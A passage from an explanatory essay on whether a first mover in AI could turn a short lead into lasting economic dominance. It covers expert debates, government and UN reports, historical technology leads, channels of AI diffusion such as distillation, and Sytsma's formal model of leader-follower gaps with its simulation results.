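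The company would also need help from existing businesses, which could demand a large share of the gains. ASML, for example, could wait six months and make a deal with the second AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around this by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or offering its suppliers more money. Davidson answered that ASML had built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, and that even a much more efficient newcomer would need months to replace those factories. That delay could use up much of a six-month lead. He conceded that ASML would lose its bargaining power if the leader could hold its rivals back for years, for instance by sabotage.

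Kokotajlo was more confident overall. He thought a company could sell products such as drugs and software, spend the income on raw materials and labour, and use those to build a robot economy that it kept for itself. He also thought even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the world if it were far enough ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He withdrew this claim for a case in which Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, because the United States would catch up quickly.

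Much of their disagreement is about timing. Davidson thinks AI software might level off years before robots transform industry, which would give followers time to get equally good AI. Kokotajlo expects the software gains and the industrial transformation to overlap, so the leader would already have most of the useful factories when its rivals caught up. On a Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss a third possibility, in which an authoritarian state loses the race to AGI but builds robot factories faster than the winner.

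### A second Great Divergence

The "Great Divergence" is historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) whether AI might cause another. The White House repeated the question in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026), part of the president's annual economic report.

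The Council does not give a firm answer. It compares countries on AI investment, performance and use, and finds the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China, although the Chinese government was expected to spend another $56 billion in 2025. The United States had about 74% of the computing power in a database of AI supercomputers, but that database covered only 10% to 20% of the world total.

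The gap is smaller for the models themselves. According to a late 2025 Microsoft report cited by the Council, seven countries had models among the world's best 200, and the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States. Use is even more widely spread. The United States accounted for 19% of visits to ChatGPT and middle-income countries for half of all generative AI use in 2024, though low-income countries accounted for less than 1%. A large American lead in investment has so far produced a much smaller lead in models, which fits Davidson's worry about diffusion.

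The Council also collected forecasts of how much AI will add to GDP. They range from around 1% to 45%, and most cover about ten years. Even the highest would leave the United States well short of half the world economy. If AI made American output 45% higher and did nothing for anyone else, the American share would rise from 25% to about 33%.

These forecasts assume that AI replaces only some human labour. For AI that could do every human task, the Council cites a 2001 estimate by Robin Hanson of 45% growth per year. If the United States grew that fast while everyone else grew at 3%, it would pass half of world output in just over three years. The Council says such AI deserves further study but leaves it out of its analysis, so its paper has little bearing on Davidson's scenario.

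The Council describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for American AI dominance, which shows that a government can want such a lead. It also praises Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. Such a partnership could become the core of the trading bloc Davidson describes, though cooperating on chips is a much smaller step than cutting off the rest of the world.

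### Countries without frontier AI

Poorer countries could fall behind even if nobody tried to exclude them. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warns in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could widen gaps between countries that had been narrowing, because countries start with such different levels of wealth, skills and infrastructure. In some rich countries, two in three people use AI tools, compared with about 5% in many poor ones, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*.

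A country can also suffer from automation elsewhere. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) estimated how exposed jobs in 141 countries are to frontier AI. Rich countries were substantially more exposed than poor ones, because more of their people do office work. Jobs in Tajikistan had below-average exposure, but workers in Russia send home money equal to 37% of Tajikistan's GDP. When Murugan included the exposure of that income, Tajikistan was above average.

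Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* makes the stronger claim that countries without a frontier AI developer could become permanently dependent on those that have one. Americans can vote to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, but citizens of other countries would face the same job losses and cyberattacks without that power over the companies responsible.

Leicht cites events from 2026 as evidence that access is fragile. In April, Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos model to a small group of organisations, which initially included no company or government outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to widen access, the US government intervened. By late May a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. The government later used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to another leading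 model, Claude Fable 5.

Leicht worries that small delays could compound as AI takes over more research and production, though two months may not matter much if a new product takes two years to reach the market. He also worries that in areas such as finance and cyberdefence, a good system is of little use against a better one. He expects the countries left behind to keep getting richer by today's standards, but their exports would buy a shrinking share of what the leaders produced, and their influence over the leaders would decline.

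Leicht thinks the worst response would be for these countries to shut out American AI and protect their own weaker versions. Their companies would have to use inferior tools, become less competitive, and need still more protection. He recommends offering sites and electricity for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models, and investing in things the leaders will continue to need, such as Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory chips, and German and Japanese manufacturing. This strategy builds on Davidson's second objection, because a leader that depends on foreign suppliers has to share some of its gains with them. Leicht warns that none of these positions would last forever.

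His argument assumes that AI progress continues and that American developers collect most of the gains, so it cannot show that a lead would last. He also counts both China and the United States as leaders, so most countries could become dependent without any one country gaining a monopoly.

### Why most economists expect much less

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was for American GDP to grow by about 2.5% a year, slightly above official projections.

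The surveyed economists gave an average probability of 14% to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. Their median forecast for that scenario was growth of only 3.5% a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, that would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would be at 2.5%. Even if no other country gained anything from AI, the American share of world output would rise only from about 25% to 29%.

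The economists gave several reasons. Growth has rarely departed far from its historical rate, even after inventions as important as electricity and computers, and companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. An ageing population means fewer workers. Infrastructure shortages could delay the use of AI, and governments may restrict it.

Tasks that AI cannot do would also limit how much it speeds up production. If a product takes 100 hours of work and AI does 80 of them instantly, the other 20 remain, so production is at most five times as fast. Better AI would not help until it could do some of those 20 hours too. Davidson's feedback loop needs AI and robots to do nearly everything, including building more robots, whereas the survey's rapid scenario still leaves some work to people. The economists' forecast is therefore evidence about a world similar, but not identical, to the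 one Davidson describes.

Some economists take explosive growth seriously. Karger and colleagues cite models in which automating both production and research makes growth accelerate without a fixed limit. They also cite one analysis that puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. They found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

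## The case that diffusion and competition would end any lead

Earlier technological leaders all lost their leads, often while trying hard to keep them. People who expect the same of AI think its methods are unusually easy to copy. They also doubt that a leader could earn much from AI without foreign factories, workers and customers, who would learn from it.

### Three leads that ended

In the late eighteenth century Britain had the world's best textile machinery and tried to keep it at home. It barred skilled mechanics from leaving the country until 1825 and banned the export of textile machinery until 1843, according to the textbook *A History of Western Society*. Many mechanics left anyway. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, took British methods to what is now Belgium. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode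 Island by the early 1790s, about two decades after Richard Arkwright patented the design.

Smugglers also got machines out of Britain. They loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even buy insurance, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on the period. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used Board of Trade records to show that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. After 1825, for example, the law let mechanics leave but still barred the export of their machines. In the 1826 Commons debate *Exportation of Machinery*, a speaker complained that British manufacturers could not fill £20,000 of orders while skilled artisans emigrated to build the same machines abroad.

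Britain had sole use of its spinning machines for only about twenty years, but it remained the leading industrial country for most of a century, until the United States overtook it in manufacturing.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026), the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls it the closest historical parallel to a decisive lead in AI. A huge Soviet programme ended the monopoly, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. The United States still had a much larger arsenal for years afterwards.

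Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, note that these weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get and governments can try to control. They see no equivalent for AI, because the core techniques are well known and a rival state can match the best models within months. They think export controls on chips do much less than controls on uranium to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

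American companies led the semiconductor industry from the invention of the integrated circuit in the late 1950s until the mid-1980s, when Japanese companies overtook them in worldwide sales. Sytsma attributes the end of both this lead and Britain's to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. American companies later regained first place in sales, but much of the most advanced manufacturing had moved to Taiwan and South Korea. According to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, any country would now find it extremely difficult and costly to make advanced chips alone. The United States and its allies still have an advantage at nearly every step. This fits Davidson's view that a bloc has a better chance of keeping a lead than a single state.

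But an alliance has more companies to police. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarine propellers had become much quieter. Investigators traced the change to advanced milling machines that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold in breach of the rules, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts.

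These cases suggest that leads end, but they are weaker evidence that leads end quickly. Even the shortest lead lasted four years, while the company in Davidson's example needed less than nine months to outgrow the world once its capital was doubling every month. Sceptics therefore need a reason to think AI will spread faster than earlier technologies, or that the leader will grow more slowly than Davidson's example assumes.

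### How AI know-how gets out

Researchers published most of the basic methods behind today's models, so anyone entering the field can start from them. Companies have become less open about newer methods, which makes other channels of diffusion more important.

Staff who leave take with them practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Electric cars are a recent example. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2024 newspaper report that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees now work for competing Chinese companies. An AI company can pay people to stay or bar them from joining a rival for a while, but those who leave still have that knowledge.

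A rival that steals a model's weights may still not know how to train the next version. The theft therefore helps the rival less with future progress than with current work, unless the model can do AI research itself.

Competitors also learn from a working product that a result is possible, which saves them from spending years on a dead end, and they can study how the product behaves.

Distillation is a more systematic way to learn from a product. A follower with a reasonably good model of its own would do it roughly as follows.

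1. It collects many questions of the kind it wants its model to answer, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It buys access to the leader's model, submits the questions and saves the answers, including the reasoning if the leader shows it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the mathematics.
4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining answers.
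5. It tests the result, finds the weak spots and collects more questions about them.

In the fourth step, the follower's model assigns a probability to each token, or short piece of text, in a saved answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gives this token after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. If the model gives the right token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the total. At 80% it adds only 0.2. After enough examples, the model starts to give similar answers to questions that were not in the set.

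Copying a leading model by training on its answers can be very cheap. By Graylin's figures, OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens of output from its GPT-5.5 model in spring 2026. At that price, a million answers of 4,000 tokens each would have cost $120,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. The follower also has to pay for its own base model and the extra training, and it may copy the leader's abilities only on the kinds of question it asked. The leader can make copying harder by closing suspicious accounts, hiding its model's reasoning or keeping its best model off the market.

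Rivals can also make the same discovery independently, which secrecy does not prevent. Independent discovery becomes more likely when many well-funded teams work on the same problem with similar tools.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how the channels can combine. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training method secret, but everyone could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek, a Chinese company under American export controls, released R1, a comparable model, four months later. According to Forethought, DeepSeek had copied American training techniques and improved on them. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation too, though outsiders cannot tell how much that contributed. DeepSeek published its method and R1's weights. It also trained several smaller open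 models on R1's answers, so companies that had never seen OpenAI's method could build on the same approach.

A leader that wants to stay ahead has to deal with all of these channels at once. If it had an independent 90% chance of closing each of six channels, it would have only a 53% chance of closing them all. Some channels help followers less than others, though. A follower that learns only that a method works still has to reproduce it, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

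### Progress in many small pieces

Robin Hanson, whose 2008 debate with Yudkowsky began the modern argument, agrees that change will be rapid once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he expects it to happen across the whole world rather than inside one project. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, a blog post from about a decade after the debate, he argues that one team could jump far ahead only if AI progress were unusually "lumpy", meaning it came in a few big advances. Researchers who study innovation in general have found that most of its value comes from many small advances.

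Suppose a year's progress consists of 1,000 equally useful advances, and 20 companies find 50 each. If one company keeps its 50 secret and the others publish theirs, its rivals miss only 5% of the year's progress. If the year's progress came as a single advance, the company that found it could keep all of that progress from its rivals.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expects intelligence to advance through many small improvements because he thinks it resembles living organisms and industrial economies, which improve that way. Academics, he says, like to reduce things to a simple essence instead.

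Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence against this view. The Google DeepMind program learned the board game Go without any human games and quickly surpassed versions that had relied on human knowledge. Hanson replied that one large advance is weak evidence of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake should barely change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test using citations, since big advances attract more of them than small ones. If AI progress depended unusually heavily on a few big advances, a few papers should have an unusually large share of the field's citations. He expected to find nothing unusual. He conceded that the test would fail if citations depended only on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance.

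One reader objected that small advances can have a sudden combined effect. Before 1945, many improvements in atomic bomb design added no explosive power individually, but together they produced a weapon equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT. AI might cross a similar threshold when it can automate the last few tasks in AI research. But every rival that had kept up with the small improvements would be close to the same threshold, so the lead might still be short.

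Hanson argued in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) that advances that come in very large jumps are rare, as are technologies that broadly improve abilities and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three features should be rarer still. If each feature occurred in one technology in ten, independently of the others, only one in a thousand would have all three. But the features may not be independent, because an AI that greatly improved its owner's research could produce both big advances and better ways to hide them.

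### Who would collect the gains

Davidson pointed out that an AI company earns nothing from designing a better machine until somebody builds it, and that most of the factories are abroad. He thinks a government ban on selling to those factories would massively reduce AI companies' revenue and might shift the business to Chinese competitors.

How a buyer and a seller divide the gain from an AI depends on competition among sellers. Suppose an AI that costs $1 million a year to run could add $10 million a year to the value of a factory's output. A sole seller could keep nearly all of the $9 million gain, but if two equally good sellers competed, nearly all of it would go to the factory.

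Suppose the second company's AI is worse and adds only $8 million. It can still drop its price to $1 million, which would leave the factory $7 million better off. To win the sale, the leader has to leave the factory at least as well off, so it can charge no more than $3 million. At that price its profit is $2 million, the difference between what the two systems add. If the factory's competitors also use AI, the factory and its competitors will all have to cut their prices, and much of the gain will pass to their customers.

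Graylin thinks this is already happening. He helped write a Stanford study of 51 successful uses of AI in business. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI worked alone and passed difficult cases to people, and 30% where people had to approve its work. Most of the hardest problems were in reorganising the business and preparing data. Graylin concludes that the benefit goes to the company using the AI, and eventually to its customers. But the productivity figures don't show who gets the money, since a business could become 71% more productive and pay much of the gain to its AI supplier. The study also covered only successes, so it is weak evidence of typical results.

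His historical example is Cisco, which sold networking equipment during the internet boom. In March 2000 it was the most valuable company in the world, worth about $555 billion. Its shares then fell by more than 85% and did not regain their peak until December 2025, although its revenue kept growing and the internet transformed the economy. Cisco's history shows that investors can pay far too much for a company that is right about a technology, but it is weaker evidence that such companies fail to earn money.

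The most awkward counterexample, which Graylin himself raises, is Anthropic, whose annualised revenue grew about fortyfold between the start of 2025 and May 2026, to $44 billion. He attributes this largely to a rush for AI agents that had no close substitute at the time, and he expects cheaper models to end it. Anthropic was never the only seller, so its growth also suggests that a developer can earn a great deal even with strong competitors.

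### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will change the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. They write about AI's effect on society in general, but if they are right, a first mover would find it hard to turn a short technical lead into a dominant share of output.

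They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, each person's or company's decision to adopt a product, and wider diffusion, in which organisations, habits and laws change. Better methods can arrive suddenly without speeding up the other three stages.

Electricity is their main precedent. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Companies in many industries had to experiment to find out what worked.

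Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car cannot safely learn by crashing millions of times.

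Much useful knowledge is also unwritten and exists only inside organisations. An AI may have to learn each workplace separately, and companies may refuse to share their data with its developer. This would make it harder for a leader to train an AI for a job once and then take over the whole industry.

Many people can use AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. These figures are early, and AI use has grown a great deal since.

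A first mover might avoid the slowest part of this process by starting new companies designed around AI, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool would have done. Those companies would have no old habits to change, but they would still need permits, customers and practical experience. In medicine or transport, they would also face the same safety rules as everyone else.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis but now pay more attention to AI that improves itself. Their original essay discussed it only briefly, because they thought better AI design could not remove obstacles in the outside world. In a footnote to the September 2025 guide, they acknowledged that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeded. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, for example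 from self-improvement. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced a research organisation that would, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. The three still expect human and organisational change to set the pace and highly capable models to remain widely available. Both expectations count against a lasting monopoly, but the three allow an exception for self-improvement, the mechanism on which Bostrom, Eth and Davidson base the case for one.

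### Replies from the other side

A leader does not have to sell its technology, and a modern state can enforce an export ban far better than Britain could. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* points out that even foreign companies now make an extra effort to comply with American restrictions because they fear the penalties.

However, a leader that refuses to sell loses income and customers, and it can encourage competitors. Britain's ban on exporting machines gave machine-makers a reason to set up abroad.

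Another reply is that past technologies did not improve themselves. Machine tools helped to make better machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design chips, but people still had to do most of the research. If AI could do all AI research, history would be a poor guide to how long a follower needs to catch up.

Gradual adoption does not settle whether a lead would last. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the effects of AI could arrive slowly and still be fundamentally different from those of any earlier technology. Slow adoption helps followers if they can catch up technically in the meantime, but much less if the leader's research accelerates in secret while the rest of the economy is still adjusting.

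The last reply is that not every country catches up. The Industrial Revolution spread to Belgium and the United States within decades, but Mali fell further behind. Its income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is now about a twenty-fifth. Britain's income per person had to grow only about 0.7% a year faster than Mali's to produce that change. Mali was free to adopt many of the same technologies but lacked much of the money, infrastructure and training needed to use them.

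New technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, found that the internet arrived in poor countries about six years after it reached rich ones. But the gap between how intensively rich and poor countries use a technology after it arrives has been widening. Robots could follow the same pattern because they save less money where wages are low. If a robot costs $20,000 a year, a company saves money by replacing a worker who earns $50,000 but loses money by replacing one who earns $3,000.

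Mali's experience shows that a large economic gap can last for two centuries after the technology has spread, but not that one leader can stay ahead of everyone, because Britain lost its lead to other rich countries during the same period. The closest followers of a first mover in AI would be companies and states that already have money, chips and skilled researchers, and history suggests that these are the hardest to hold back.

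## A formal model of when a lead widens and when it closes

Diffusion narrows a technological lead, while faster research and growth can widen it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma, an economist at RAND, combines both effects in a model of two rival economies, a leader and a follower.

Sytsma calls a temporary head start a first-mover advantage. It becomes a decisive economic advantage if feedback widens it until the follower could not feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. Even a small lead could therefore become decisive if feedback widens it, while a large lead that is shrinking is only a first-mover advantage.

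### The gaps between leader and follower

The model tracks four main gaps:

- The technology gap, Δx, is how much more productive the leader's technology makes each unit of labour, whether a person or an AI does the work.
- The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more labour per person the leader has once its AI workers count too.
- The hardware gap, Δh, is the leader's advantage in the chips, data centres and energy that run AI.
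- The income gap, Δy, is the difference in output per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the two sides are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The income gap follows from the others:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital per person (machines and buildings, for example), and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader has technology twice as good as the follower's and three times as much labour, including AI, but the same machines. The leader's income is then 6^0.7, or about 3.5, times the follower's. The extra income pays for more machines, and the ratio reaches 6 once capital has fully adjusted. Capital adjusts at once in some versions of the model and gradually in others, where it takes about ten years to get halfway at a depreciation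 rate of 10%.

Once the head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations describe how the gaps change each year:

Δx′ = λx·Δx + β·Δz

Δz′ = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

The technology gap changes by λx times its own size plus β times the deployment gap. The deployment gap changes by λz times its own size plus ρ times the technology gap.

λx is the balance between diffusion and self-reinforcing progress. At −0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader build still better AI fast enough to outweigh diffusion, as a software intelligence explosion might. β measures learning by doing, since a country that runs millions of AI workers sees where they fail and can improve them. ρ measures how far better AI leads to wider use. λz is negative throughout, because the leader eventually runs out of new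 places to use AI while the follower is still adopting it.

### The test when hardware is plentiful

If λx and λz are both negative, the outcome depends on how strongly the technology and deployment gaps reinforce each other. A technology gap of 1 adds ρ a year to the deployment gap, which also shrinks at the rate |λz|, so a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|. That deployment gap can in turn sustain a technology gap of βρ/(λxλz). The lead grows if this value is more than 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is less than 1.

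The general test comes from looking for a solution in which both gaps grow at the same rate s, so that Δx = Ae^(st) and Δz = Be^(st). Putting these into the equations gives (s − λx)A = βB and (s − λz)B = ρA. Multiplying the two and cancelling AB leaves

(s − λx)(s − λz) = βρ

or, written out,

s² − (λx + λz)s + (λxλz − βρ) = 0

The two solutions for s add up to λx + λz, and their product is λxλz − βρ. The lead closes only if both solutions are negative, which requires a negative sum and a positive product:

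λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

If λx is positive and λz is negative, λxλz is negative and the second condition fails. So in this model, even weak self-reinforcing progress widens the lead.

Two of Sytsma's scenarios illustrate the test. When the two λs are equal, s = λ ± √(βρ), and the larger solution determines the long-run outcome.

| | Scaling wall | Flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx and λz | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
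| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 each |
| λxλz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Larger value of s | −0.18 | +0.7 |

In the "scaling wall" scenario, advantages fade quickly and little feedback sustains them, so the gap has a half-life of just under four years. Because the gap is the logarithm of the lead, a fourfold lead becomes twofold after about four years and 1.4-fold after eight.

In the "flywheel" scenario, diffusion is nearly as fast, but use and quality strongly reinforce each other. The gap, measured as the logarithm of the income ratio, grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. At that rate it doubles about every year, which roughly squares the ratio. An income lead of 10% becomes 21% after one year and 47% after two, and after five years the leader is 23 times as rich. This growth does not depend on AI improving itself.

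### How income can buy a lasting hardware lead

A flywheel that grew so fast would soon need more chips and electricity than the leader had. In the model, hardware becomes the limit once the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. The leader then learns only from the AI it can actually run, so Δh replaces Δz in the technology equation. The hardware gap has an equation of its own:

Δh′ = μ·Δy + λh·Δh

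μ measures how strongly an income lead speeds up the growth of the hardware gap. λh is negative and measures how quickly that gap fades as the follower builds its own capacity.

The feedback now runs through money. A richer leader buys more hardware and runs more AI, and what it learns improves its technology and makes it richer still. If capital adjusts at once, Δy = Δx + Δh, and the same algebra gives the condition for the lead to widen when λx is negative:

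βμ > λx(λh + μ)

ρ drops out, because a stronger wish to use AI makes no difference when there is nothing left to run it on.

For the flywheel scenario, Sytsma sets μ at 0.1 and λh at −0.2. The left side is then 0.09 and the right side 0.02, so the lead still widens, but s falls from 0.7 to 0.15. A 10% income lead would take about 20 years to become eightfold.

A hardware shortage can also reverse the outcome. In the "stable gap" scenario, all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the lead would widen because βρ (0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.0225). When hardware is short, the lead closes because βμ (0.01) is below the right side of the inequality (0.015). The lead's half-life is then about 32 years, so it would feel permanent to most people living through it.

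This kind of lead lasts because a much poorer follower cannot keep up with the leader's spending. A follower half as rich could match it by spending twice the share of its output on hardware. But if the leader were a hundred times richer and spent a tenth of its output on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of the leader's spending.

### What the simulations found

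Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. Some ranges have a historical basis, such as the one for λz, which draws on how quickly people adopted smartphones. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months.

| Length of head start | Lead closes (capital adjusts fast / slowly) | Hundredfold income gap, fast capital | Hundredfold income gap, slow capital |
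|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

The length of the head start hardly changes how often the lead closes, because it does not appear in the test. It does affect how far ahead the leader is when feedback takes over. With average draws and fast capital, a two-year head start makes the leader about seven times as rich before feedback or diffusion has any effect, while a three-month head start makes it about 1.3 times as rich.

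A hundredfold gap is an extreme benchmark, because a leader starting from equality would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years to reach it. The remaining 16% to 38% of runs also pass the formal test for a decisive economic advantage, but the leader in those runs ends up only about 30% richer on average. A run passes the formal test if the gap is widening, which is a much weaker condition than the verbal definition's requirement that the follower cannot recover.

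Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Another 80 depended on the hardware loop, and two on the flywheel alone, because a growing flywheel usually runs into a hardware limit. In a later summary, Sytsma reports that the median run took about 10 years to reach that gap with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

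### Whether the follower could still respond

Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The more effective policy, "full-stack denial", represents restrictions on the leader's advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Its strong version cuts β and μ by 30%, lowers λx by 0.06 and increases the effect of hardware shortages.

Strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 11.5% of cases with self-reinforcing AI progress and 92.8% of cases without it. A milder policy, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and procurement rules to limit the leader's sales in other countries. Its strong version prevented a hundredfold gap in 0.8% of cases with self-reinforcing progress and 19.3% of cases without it.

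The success rate against self-reinforcing progress is low partly because the assumed policy is small. It lowers λx by 0.06, which makes λx negative only if it started below 0.06, and the simulations include values up to 0.5. Denial also requires the poorer side, or its friends, to control something that the leader needs and cannot quickly replace.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The cases with self-reinforcing progress support this, since strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time when it began early. The other cases support it less well, because at the same fivefold gap, success rose from 30% with weak denial to 93% with strong denial, while starting strong denial earlier made little difference.

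### Why the percentages are not probabilities

The simulation results count random draws, so they depend on the ranges. λx could fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50 with equal likelihood, which means that about 62.5% of the draws included self-reinforcing progress from the start. No run with a positive λx can converge, so the published totals imply roughly this split:

| Outcome after 20 years | λx positive (about 2,500 runs) | λx negative (about 1,500 runs) |
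|---|---|---|
| Lead is closing | 0% | 56% |
| Lead is widening, but below a hundredfold | 22% | 38% |
| Hundredfold income gap | 78% | 5% |

Without self-reinforcing progress, the lead closes more often than not and rarely reaches a hundredfold. The lead reached a hundredfold in 51% of all 4,000 runs. If the chance of self-reinforcing progress were 20% instead of 62.5%, with everything else unchanged, that share would be about 20%.

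The upper limit for λx is uncertain. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, or 1.4 a year in logarithms. If automated research made progress four times as fast, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. He assumed that half of this counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after diffusion. This gives an upper limit of 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5. Earlier studies offer some support for the half, but the quarter is only an assumption. If only a tenth remained, the upper limit would be 0.21, and about 41% of draws would include self-reinforcing progress.

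This estimate also doesn't match the model's equation. It describes a leader that pulls away at a steady speed, whereas the equation multiplies λx by the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. At larger gaps, the lead widens faster in the model than the estimate implies.

β and ρ have no data behind them at all, and Sytsma drew both evenly between 0 and 1. Their product then averages 0.25. When λx is negative, λxλz can be at most 0.108, so the average feedback is more than twice as strong as the fastest diffusion in the sample. If hardware were always plentiful, the lead would close in only about one in seven of the draws with a negative λx. Hardware limits largely explain why the actual figure is over half.

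Economists disagree about whether β is above zero. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) has a similar loop for individual companies, in which a better model attracts more users and their data improve the model. If the loop is strong enough, a stable market of several firms turns into a winner-takes-all monopoly. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), experience makes a model cheaper to adapt to particular jobs but does not improve the underlying model. In Sytsma's terms, that would make β zero, which would stop both the flywheel and the hardware loop. Only self-reinforcing progress could then keep the lead widening.

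Sytsma chose wide parameter ranges to look for patterns that hold under many assumptions, and in his summary he describes the findings as "structural dynamics rather than calibrated forecasts". Lowering the threshold from a hundredfold to a fiftyfold gap changed the share of runs that reached it by only about one percentage point, and changing α to 0.1 made even less difference. These checks do not show what would happen with other ranges for λx, β and ρ.

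### What the equations leave out

The main model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix, Sytsma tries a more general formula, in which labour per person is

(1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε), with ε = (σ − 1)/σ

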